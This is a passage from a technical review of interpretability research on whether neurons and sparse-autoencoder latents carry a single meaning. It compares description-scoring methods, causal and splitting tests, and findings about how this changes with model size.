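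These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because later explainers did much better. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their explainer wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron, and they kept the one with the highest simulation score. They also trained a small model to do the simulating, which helped cut the cost to about five cents per neuron.

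On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, fewer than the explainer did. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151 for the 2023 study, though the two studies used different models and texts.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed simpler tests for the latents of sparse autoencoders. In detection, a language model reads a description and picks which of several excerpts activate the latent. If the description is "words for American football positions", it should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of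 the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. Guessing scores 50% on both tests.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for simulation. On 81 descriptions that people had also rated, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

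Paulo and colleagues also used these tests to compare neurons with autoencoder latents. They counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons there, which raised the neurons' scores. The median scores were:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
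| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Llama neurons scored barely above chance, although Choi and colleagues reported good descriptions for neurons in a version of the same model. The two studies used different scoring scales and also chose texts differently. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 of the neuron's most activating excerpts and five random ones, while Paulo and colleagues drew activating examples evenly from the whole range of activation strengths. The most likely explanation is that a short description can fit a neuron's strongest activations but miss most of the weaker ones, as in the SoLU experiment.

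More recent results for neurons are scarce because most researchers now score autoencoder latents. In tests Kopf and colleagues published in 2025, the best single descriptions of GPT-2 XL and Llama neurons were only moderately better than chance. *NeuronScope* (2026), which is about polysemantic neurons, still uses the correlation from the 2023 procedure.

### What a low score can mean

A neuron with several unrelated meanings will often get a low score, because no short description covers them all. But a low score can have several other causes, such as a poor description. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues show five descriptions from the same explainer, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best description was that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". Without that attempt, the neuron would have looked impossible to describe.

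A description's score also depends on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to food, especially leftovers. When the explainer was given the examples that activated the latent most strongly, its description captured the theme and scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

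A good description can also score poorly because of the simulator. Another latent, which fires on web addresses containing a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part of each address activated it. Similarly, the average score for Choi and colleagues' automated descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38 when they used a simulator without special training on the same neurons and descriptions.

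Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires can get a mediocre score if it doesn't predict how strongly. Suppose that a neuron fires rarely, and that its activations when it does have mean m and standard deviation s. If the simulator predicts the same value for every firing and zero elsewhere, the correlation is about

m / √(m² + s²).

If s equals m, the score is 0.71. A neuron that fires only on "apple" could therefore miss the 0.8 threshold just because the strength of its firing varies unpredictably.

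OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron without a good short explanation might be highly polysemantic, or might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A neuron that tracks entropy would be an example of the second case if the explainer had never learned thermodynamics. Other units are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and it scored 0.6 on detection.

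One experiment suggests that GPT-4's limitations do not fully explain the neurons' low scores. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, then repeatedly asked GPT-4 to explain each direction and adjusted it to fit the simulated activations better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions in the layer well. But the search favoured such directions, so the result does not show that the neurons had several meanings.

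### Errors that a high score can hide

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for text that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the explanation.

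Even among the best-explained 0.6% of neurons, on average only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, didn't fire on "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The audit was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations from the strongest activations.

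The small number of excerpts helps explain why these errors went unnoticed. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five excerpts that activate it most strongly all contain "2000", as predicted. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

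A second meaning can go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose a neuron fires rarely and always with the same strength, with 64% of its firings on Korean text and 36% on academic citations. The description "Korean text" predicts the Korean firings perfectly and misses the citations, but its correlation with the activations is still about √0.64, or 0.8, so it passes. If the neuron fires a little more strongly on Korean, the five top excerpts may contain no citations, and the score will then be close to 1.

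Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 evaluation measures for such weaknesses. They took the right label for a unit and made two altered versions, one too narrow, by randomly removing half of the inputs it covered, and one too broad, by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many as before. Either change should lower the score. A measure passed if the score fell in more than 90% of cases, both for real units and for simulated ones that matched their label exactly.

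Only five measures passed: F1, overlap (IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample. When half were the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, as in the 2023 procedure, making the label too broad lowered the score for only about 60% of the real units. Few of the extra inputs covered by the broader label appeared in such a sample, so they could not lower the score.

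They also measured how well the scores distinguished right from wrong descriptions for units with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation scored 0.88 with random sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 0. Random sampling therefore seems better, but it needs many more inputs to catch a rarely active neuron firing.

The test may also give a different score when someone repeats it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 autoencoder latents per experiment in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. The closer this share is to 1, the more consistent each latent's score is across repeats.

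| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

In tests on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, simulation scores hardly depended on how the researchers phrased a description, but drawing different examples almost completely changed which latents scored well. The ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another. Averages over many latents were usually steadier.

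*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) warns that high scores could also depend on a simulator recognising patterns that a person wouldn't see in the description. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their trained simulator. Bills and colleagues had checked that people, too, preferred the explanations that scored well.

### Accurate descriptions with two meanings

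The main problem with this criterion is that a polysemantic neuron can meet it, and better sampling and more reliable scores would not fix that. "Cat faces or car fronts" is a short, accurate description of the standard example. A good simulator could use it to predict the neuron's activations almost perfectly, so the description would score close to 1.

Something similar happened with a real latent in Gemma 2 9B. Given the latent's strongest examples, the explainer produced a description about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given a wider range of examples, it produced a description that covered buffers and similar things, or colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. A higher score can therefore indicate that the description covers a second meaning.

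The latent's examples also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, so "words containing 'buff'" might describe it better than either of these. As with "bank", the number of meanings depends on whether a string of letters counts as a concept. The scores can't show which count is right, because both descriptions could predict the same activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues explicitly allow a description to combine concepts, as in "water OR river". They treat a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for any of several concepts, and a description that names only one of them as too narrow. This approach is right for judging a description's accuracy, but it does not show how many meanings a neuron has. The number of descriptions a method produces, such as PRISM's five, does not show this either.

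### Limiting the length of the description

Paulo and colleagues say that current scores ignore the length of the description, and that they intend to include it in future measures because shorter descriptions are generally more useful. The simplest way to use length to detect polysemantic neurons would be to call a neuron monosemantic if some description below a fixed length predicts it well.

A word limit would not work, since "cats or cars" has only three words. A more careful version could measure length in bits, so that a phrase with probability p has length −log₂ p. If "cat" and "car" each have a probability of one in 1,000, each is about 10 bits long, and naming both takes at least about 20. But "monotreme", the word for egg-laying mammals such as the platypus, might have a probability of one in a million, which also makes it about 20 bits long. A limit strict enough to reject the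 cat-and-car neuron would then also reject a monotreme neuron, only because monotremes are rarely mentioned.

A better idea is to ask whether describing the inputs together is shorter than describing each group separately:

saving = (total length of the separate descriptions) − (length of the shortest joint description).

Suppose "knife", "fork" and "spoon" take 12 bits each and "cutlery" takes 14. Using "cutlery" instead of listing all three makes the description 36 − 14 = 22 bits shorter. English has no shorter way to pick out exactly cats and cars than listing them. This version of the test therefore separates the cutlery neuron from the cat-and-car neuron, which counting clusters could not do.

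However, it only works because English has the word "cutlery". A language without that word would make the cutlery neuron look polysemantic, and one with a common word for "cat or car" would make the cat-and-car neuron look monosemantic. A theorem in information theory limits this effect by showing that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant. But the constant is the length of a translator between the languages, which may be far longer than any description of a neuron, so the limit is too loose to help much here.

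The vagueness of ordinary language is another problem. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's explanations. They ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A vague phrase can be short and still seem to cover many inputs, so an explainer can easily use one to meet a length limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

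A program would be precise, but it would favour different neurons. Checking for the letters "buff" takes one short line of code, while recognising a cat's face takes an entire image classifier, so neurons that detect spelling would look simpler than neurons that detect ordinary objects. The choice of language therefore affects the result, as the choice of labels or embedding does in other tests.

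### High scores in random networks

Networks with random weights are also a useful check on description scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random version:

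- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place

They also included a control in which the model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if it had appeared before. For each autoencoder, they described 100 randomly chosen latents and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

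In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Fuzzing can still distinguish an autoencoder's learned latents from arbitrary directions. Paulo and colleagues tried the opposite combination, a random autoencoder on a trained model, and its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained autoencoder. But the experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that fuzzing may not reveal whether the language model itself has learned anything.

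One reply is that random networks pass on structure from their input. Suppose an input x combines a few active features z along directions D, so that x = Dz. A random layer with weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active along different directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. In a random transformer, a given word tends to produce similar activations each time it appears, so a latent can detect that word reliably. The control removed this consistency, and its scores fell to chance.

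Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders might be faithfully describing this simple kind of computation. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they are, and they did not determine which effect mattered more. If the reply is right, a high score for a latent in a random network could be correct, because the latent could detect a single word that the description names. The score would still be poor evidence that the model had learned the concept.

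Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, to look for a difference that the scores had missed. Latents in random models usually responded to one token or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. But a wide spread could also come from a mixture of unrelated concepts. The spread was also consistently high in the control, where tokens had no stable representation.

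## Causal role and whether a unit can be split further

A short description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly and still name two unrelated things. One response is to look at what the network uses the neuron for, and not at what its inputs have in common. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, builds a definition on this idea. It starts from five criteria that researchers already use to call a unit monosemantic:

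1. The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. Its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language.
4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. It cannot be split into smaller components.

The same unit can pass one of these criteria and fail another. According to the paper, much of the apparent disagreement among researchers disappears once we separate the criteria by purpose. Some provide evidence, but not proof, that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand, which is a separate matter. Only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain".

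Judging a neuron by its causal role deals well with some of the hard cases. If later layers use a neuron's activation as a measure of entropy, the neuron has one meaning, even if the people studying it don't know the concept. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons has one meaning if the rest of the network treats them alike, however different they look.

### Looking for a single causal variable

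The obvious experiment is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or its average and seeing what changes. Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron requires that such interventions affect behaviour associated with both of its concepts. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues hold that a good feature should have downstream effects that people can interpret and that fit the conditions that activate it.

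A neuron outputs only one number, and it always sends that number through the same weights. If a cat and a car both produce an activation of 4, the next layer receives the same signal from the neuron. In that sense every neuron carries a single variable, and none would be polysemantic. A causal test can find two roles only by comparing the signal's effects in different contexts.

For example, suppose a neuron n outputs 1 for cats and cars and 0 for everything else, and two later neurons combine it with other evidence:

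cat = max(0, n + fur − 1)

car = max(0, n + metal − 1).

On a picture of a cat, n and fur are both 1 and metal is 0, so the cat output is 1. Ablating n reduces the cat output to 0 and leaves the car output unchanged. On a picture of a car, ablating n reduces only the car output. The neuron therefore has two roles, and calling it polysemantic seems right.

Now suppose that the network uses n only to rule out landscapes:

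landscape = max(0, sky − n).

If both pictures contain sky, ablating n raises the landscape output from 0 to 1 in both. The neuron responds to two kinds of input but has only one effect. Someone who looked at its top images would call it polysemantic, but it arguably passes the causal criterion, because nothing later in the network distinguishes the cats from the cars. Under the definition from Barez and colleagues, its status is unclear, since rejecting a landscape is not obviously behaviour "associated with" either cats or cars. The causal classification is more useful for explaining how this network works, but less useful for predicting what will activate the neuron.

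The toy model that Bricken and colleagues used to show that polysemanticity can occur without superposition is a similar case. Its only neuron fires for either feature A or feature B, and in both cases the model gives the same two next tokens equal probability. The model cannot tell A from B, so the only variable in its computation is "A or B". By the causal criterion, this neuron is monosemantic, although Bricken and colleagues present it as a clear example of a polysemantic one. The criterion is supposed to find the variables in the network, so A and B don't count as separate features just because each calls for a different next token in the data.

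The first pair of equations has a more serious problem. If we replace "cat" and "car" with "poodle" and "beagle", let n be a dog detector, and replace fur and metal with curly hair and short hair, the equations stay the same. Ablating the dog detector therefore lowers the poodle output on pictures of poodles and the beagle output on pictures of beagles. If different effects make the cat-and-car neuron polysemantic, they make the dog detector polysemantic too. We could avoid this by adding the two breed outputs together and measuring the effect on "dog", which is the same for both breeds. But we could also add the cat and car outputs together. A real network might provide more evidence, such as a later neuron that uses the dog detector alone to recognise kennels. The roles would then partly overlap, and someone would have to decide how much overlap is enough.

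### Swapping inputs in GPT-2

Some researchers have tried causal tests on real neurons. In *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, Brian Huang looked for neurons in GPT-2 small that resembled an ideal preposition detector, which would output 1 on every word in a list of prepositions and 0 on every other word. Huang took the ten neurons whose activations correlated best with the ideal detector's output.

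The test changes the neuron's input while the rest of the model keeps the original text. At each position, the neuron receives input from a random text that has a preposition there if the original does, and some other word if it doesn't. A neuron that only distinguishes prepositions from other words should produce about the same output as before, so the model's predictions should hardly change. For comparison, Huang also gave each neuron completely random inputs. The experiment used 10,000 samples of text, each nine tokens long.

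Huang first measured the effect on the model's loss, which depends on the probability it gives to the actual next token. The results were inconsistent, and for two of the ten neurons, completely random inputs slightly improved the model's predictions. Huang then switched to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of predicted tokens moves from the original. On this measure, swapping like for like did less damage than random swapping for all ten neurons. Recovery is the percentage by which like-for-like swapping reduces the divergence, so a drop from 0.010 to 0.004, for example, would be a recovery of 60%. Recovery was highest for the three neurons that best matched the ideal detector, but Huang considered the sample too small and noisy to establish a correlation.

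This experiment measures how well one chosen list accounts for a neuron, though Huang proposed it as a measure of how monosemantic the neuron is and argued that perfect monosemanticity is probably very rare. A neuron that fires only on "in" would score badly with a list of all prepositions, because replacing "in" with "under" would change its activation, even though its meaning is narrower than the list and not mixed. If a neuron fires equally for cats and cars, a list containing both would give it a perfect score, because swapping them leaves its activation unchanged. The experiment can therefore check a proposed variable, but it cannot show whether the variable combines two concepts.

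### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, looked in the other direction, at the earlier neurons that cause a neuron to fire. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit, and that a polysemantic neuron is a point where several circuits meet. For each of the 100 images that most activate neuron k, they calculate how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed:

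R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i.

Here A_i is the lower neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which neuron k's activation changes with it. Each image has a list of contributions. K-means sorts these lists into clusters, and each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". To find which meaning is active in a new image, one calculates its contributions and picks the nearest cluster. If neuron k is a ReLU neuron connected directly to the layer below, the derivative is a weight, and the list is the same as Foote's neuron embedding.

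In ResNet image classifiers, the method separated one neuron's responses to hairy dogs from its responses to mazes, and another's responses to lipsticks from its responses to boars. It also separated a third neuron's responses to two more closely related features, white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings.

Contributions worked better than the activations of the whole layer because they leave out things that do not affect the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, which made the layer's activations very different for those images, although these objects had little to do with why the neuron fired. Dreyer and colleagues judged the clusters by whether CLIP gave similar embeddings to the images within them. By this standard, PURE also did almost as well as clustering the images with DINOv2.

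This evaluation shows that PURE produces groups of similar-looking images, but not that each group has a separate causal role. The number of clusters was also fixed in advance, usually at two, so the method splits every neuron it receives, including monosemantic ones.

A neuron can also have two upstream circuits but only one meaning. PURE would probably split InceptionV1's dog-head unit, because left-facing and right-facing heads reach it through separate pathways. A test based only on a neuron's inputs would therefore often split a concept at the neuron where the network combines its parts.

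### Splitting the latents of sparse autoencoders

The second condition in the ICML definition is that splitting a unit further must not improve the explanation. This is easiest to test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers can train larger ones and see what happens to each latent. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder, it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

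Whether the original latent was monosemantic depends on what one wants to explain. A single latent is enough to explain how the model recognises base64, and replacing it with three would only make the explanation longer. But the split helps explain how the model handles digits within base64.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether splitting ever reaches a natural end. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and cannot be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents in size, and studied two for Gemma 2 2B.

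Completeness was tested by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A latent that improved the smaller one's reconstruction had added something new, while one that worsened it was mostly repeating what the smaller autoencoder already represented. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the latents were sorted by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller autoencoder. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smallest autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, a much bigger increase than in the autoencoder that had the latent.

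Some latents in a larger autoencoder combine several latents from a smaller one, so the larger autoencoder is not simply a finer version of the smaller. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, with "blue" and "square" both active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The penalty on activity favours the nine combined latents. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, representing both separately takes a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. One latent pointing halfway between them needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the point equally well.

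To see how common such combinations were, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their larger autoencoders. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so replacing the latents with their parts would lose a lot of information.

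The Einstein latent can be split, but that does not make it polysemantic in the ordinary sense, because "scientist" and "German" both apply to Einstein at the same time. The cat-and-car neuron, by contrast, fires for things that are either cats or cars. A definition that rejects any unit with parts would reject "bachelor", because a bachelor is both unmarried and a man. The ICML definition is more careful, because it rejects a unit only if splitting it improves the explanation. Splitting "Einstein" doesn't help explain when the latent fires, but it might help explain why the model associates Einstein with Germany.

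### Feature absorption

An autoencoder can also divide a concept in a way people would not. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used spelling as a test because the right answers are known. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell that word. Latent 1085 fired on "short" and its variants instead.

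Chanin and colleagues then ablated latents while the model was naming the first letter of "short". Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. When they removed this part of its direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, which indicated that the latent had absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

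The same arithmetic explains why. "Short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would need both every time the word appeared. Putting both directions into the "short" latent and switching the other off reduces the total activity from 2 to 1.41, if the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption occurred when one feature appeared only together with another.

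This is a hard case for the causal criterion, and the reverse of the neuron that rules out landscapes. Latent 1085 responds to a single word, so nearly every test based on its inputs would classify it as monosemantic. But it passes later layers information about the word's first letter and probably its meaning too, which are quite different kinds of information. Latent 6510 has the opposite problem, with one clear role but an odd set of inputs, "words that start with S, except 'short' and some others".

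Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of autoencoders for language models and found absorption in all of them, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts a case only if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and the expected latents do not fire at all. They chose its thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think it underestimates the true rate.

### Why latents cannot serve as ground truth

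If latents were the network's true features, researchers could use them as the missing list and count how many each neuron responds to. But the count would depend on the autoencoder. A neuron that responds to all base64 text would count as having one meaning if the autoencoder had one base64 latent, and three if it had three. Absorption would also inflate the count. A neuron that perfectly detects words starting with S would seem to respond to several features, because it would match the "starts with S" latent as well as the latents for "short" and any other word that had absorbed the letter.

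Choosing a better autoencoder size would not be enough, because someone would first need to know the right number of concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes the ideal as one latent per concept. With too few latents, some concepts must share a latent or go missing, and with too many, some latents must duplicate others or never fire. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand, though they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

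The latents that matter most may also be the least reliable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures a latent's dominance, meaning its share of the total activity on an input. In autoencoders with thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied about 8% of the activity, and sometimes over 30%. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than others and more likely to have near-duplicates. An average over all latents hides this because it gives latents that rarely fire the same weight as those that are always active.

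### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, try to define the basic units mathematically. Their central requirement is that a layer's activations can be broken down into units in only one way. Let K be the largest number of units active at once, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two units' directions, measured with a version of the dot product adapted to the network's activations. A theorem from signal processing guarantees a unique breakdown if

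μ < 1/(2K − 1).

Every overlap must be below 0.2 when three units are active, and below about 0.01 when 50 are. Real sets of units rarely meet this condition for every pair and every input, so Hu and colleagues define stability as the largest fraction q for which the condition holds when μ, the limit on overlap, only has to cover a fraction q of the pairs, and K, the limit on active units, only has to cover a fraction q of the inputs. The ideal stability is 1. Neurons generally scored low, and the latents of existing autoencoders scored higher. Hu and colleagues' new type of autoencoder scored above 0.98 on average in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

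Some researchers argue that a unique breakdown is necessary for monosemanticity but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, because two directions for "cat + car" and "cat − car" can be exactly at right angles, which makes the breakdown unique, although both mix the same two concepts. It does not seem strictly necessary either. If two latents both detect French and nothing else, the activity can be divided between them in many ways, yet each has one meaning. Uniqueness is a property of the whole set of units, so it does not settle whether any one of them is monosemantic.

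Hu and colleagues tested the connection by sampling ten units from each autoencoder and up to ten inputs that activated each unit. A unit's monosemanticity score was the largest share of those inputs that one concept or pattern could explain. If seven of ten inputs showed cats and three showed cars, the score would be 0.7. A language model judged the units from language models, with some manual checks, and people judged those from image generators. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and type of autoencoder, the rank correlation between average stability and average monosemanticity was 0.71. Within individual models, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

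The two measures are independent in that one uses directions and activity counts and the other uses judgements about inputs, but both may depend on how many latents are active at once. Two of the five types of autoencoder always kept exactly K = 50 latents active, and these had the lowest stability in nearly every setting. When K is fixed, stability is the share of pairs whose overlap is below 1/(2K − 1), so a smaller K raises this limit and makes it easier for pairs to fall below it. When Hu and colleagues reduced K from 50 to 20 for one of these types, its stability rose from 0.39 to 0.85 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.49 to 0.93 in Gemma 2 9B.

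Most of that rise would have happened even if the overlaps had stayed the same. If the overlaps follow a bell curve around zero, as Hu and colleagues expect, the easier threshold alone would raise stability to about 0.81 and 0.91. The monosemanticity score could also depend on K, because an autoencoder that must keep 50 latents active may have to include some that barely fit the input. The correlation may therefore mostly show that sparser autoencoders have cleaner latents.

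The score also depends on someone judging which inputs belong together, like the single-rule test in the SoLU experiment. Each of the 40 points is an average over many units, so the correlation cannot show whether a particular unit is polysemantic.

Even very stable units rarely matched human concepts. Hu and colleagues compared them with 2,135 basic meanings from HowNet, a database in which experts describe words by combining such meanings. Only about 1% of the meanings matched a single unit. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single unit had an average F1 of 0.31, while combinations of about 62 units reached 0.81. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the search added a unit only if it raised the score. But the low single-unit score suggests that the mathematically basic units are not the ones people would choose.

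### What is left to choose

Causal tests have an advantage over clustering images or comparing descriptions because they rely less on human judgement. Once a researcher has chosen which behaviours to explain and in how much detail, it is largely a matter of fact whether ablating a neuron has the same effect for cats as for cars, and nobody has to decide whether the pictures look alike.

Researchers must still choose which differences in behaviour count. An app that identifies dog breeds and one that sorts holiday photos could contain the same dog detector, and it would be reasonable to split it into breeds only when explaining the first app. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* makes a similar choice explicit by defining monosemanticity for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Chanin and colleagues say that a single latent for the letter L may be more useful in some contexts, and separate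 latents for upper-case and lower-case L in others.

Whether a split counts as an improvement also depends on how much extra accuracy a researcher thinks justifies a longer explanation. Three latents can usually predict at least as much as one, so if only accuracy counted, splitting would almost never stop.

Reporting a verdict at several levels of detail would make this less arbitrary, although someone would still have to choose the levels. The dog detector would pass at the level of species and fail at the level of breeds. The cat-and-car neuron would fail at both, and would pass only at a level so coarse that cats and cars counted as the same thing.

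## How the choice of measure affects findings about model size

Three research groups have studied whether neurons become more or less monosemantic as models grow. One holds that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. Another found no consistent relation. The third found that a shrinking share of neurons becomes more selective as models grow, while the rest do not. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the groups had no agreed definition of monosemanticity and each used a different proxy for it.

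### Rare firing as a sign of a single meaning

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. As initial evidence, they switched off a neuron for French text in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. This made each model worse at predicting French, but the larger models' predictions worsened less. The larger models may depend less on monosemantic neurons, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or they may have more of them. If a model has three neurons that each detect only French, losing one does little damage.

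They wanted a measure that would work during training and without labelled concepts, so they compared a neuron's activation z on the current input with its mean z̄ and variance S² on earlier inputs:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S².

The score is based on the idea that a monosemantic neuron should fire strongly but rarely. If a neuron outputs 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when it fires is (1 − p)/p. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99, and one that fires on 0.1% scores 999. The score depends on how rarely the neuron fires, not on how many things it responds to. A neuron that fires for cats and for cars, each in 0.05% of images, scores 999, while a perfect French detector scores only 8 if one text in nine is French.

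Every neuron's score averages about 1 over all inputs, because S² is the average squared distance from the mean, so comparing models requires choosing particular inputs. In a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) used three labelled collections of text with nine labels each, such as nine languages. They picked 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models and found the label on which each neuron had the highest average score. They then compared each neuron's scores on texts with that label to its scores on all texts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Both the statistic and the average score on the best label generally fell as models grew. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less monosemantic.

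Both declines could happen even if every neuron had a single meaning. Suppose the nine languages are equally common. A neuron that fires on all French texts gets a statistic of 0.89, while one that fires only on French legal texts, a tenth of the total, gets 0.09. Larger models seem to split some features into finer ones, as Gurnee and colleagues found. Narrower meanings would lower the statistic but not the average score, since the first neuron scores about 8 and the second about 9. But a neuron that detects commas scores about 1 on every language, so the average would fall if larger models devoted more neurons to things not on the list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the labels. Of the 37 neurons that best identified a programming language, 21 were for Python and none for HTML or XML.

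### Weights and offsets

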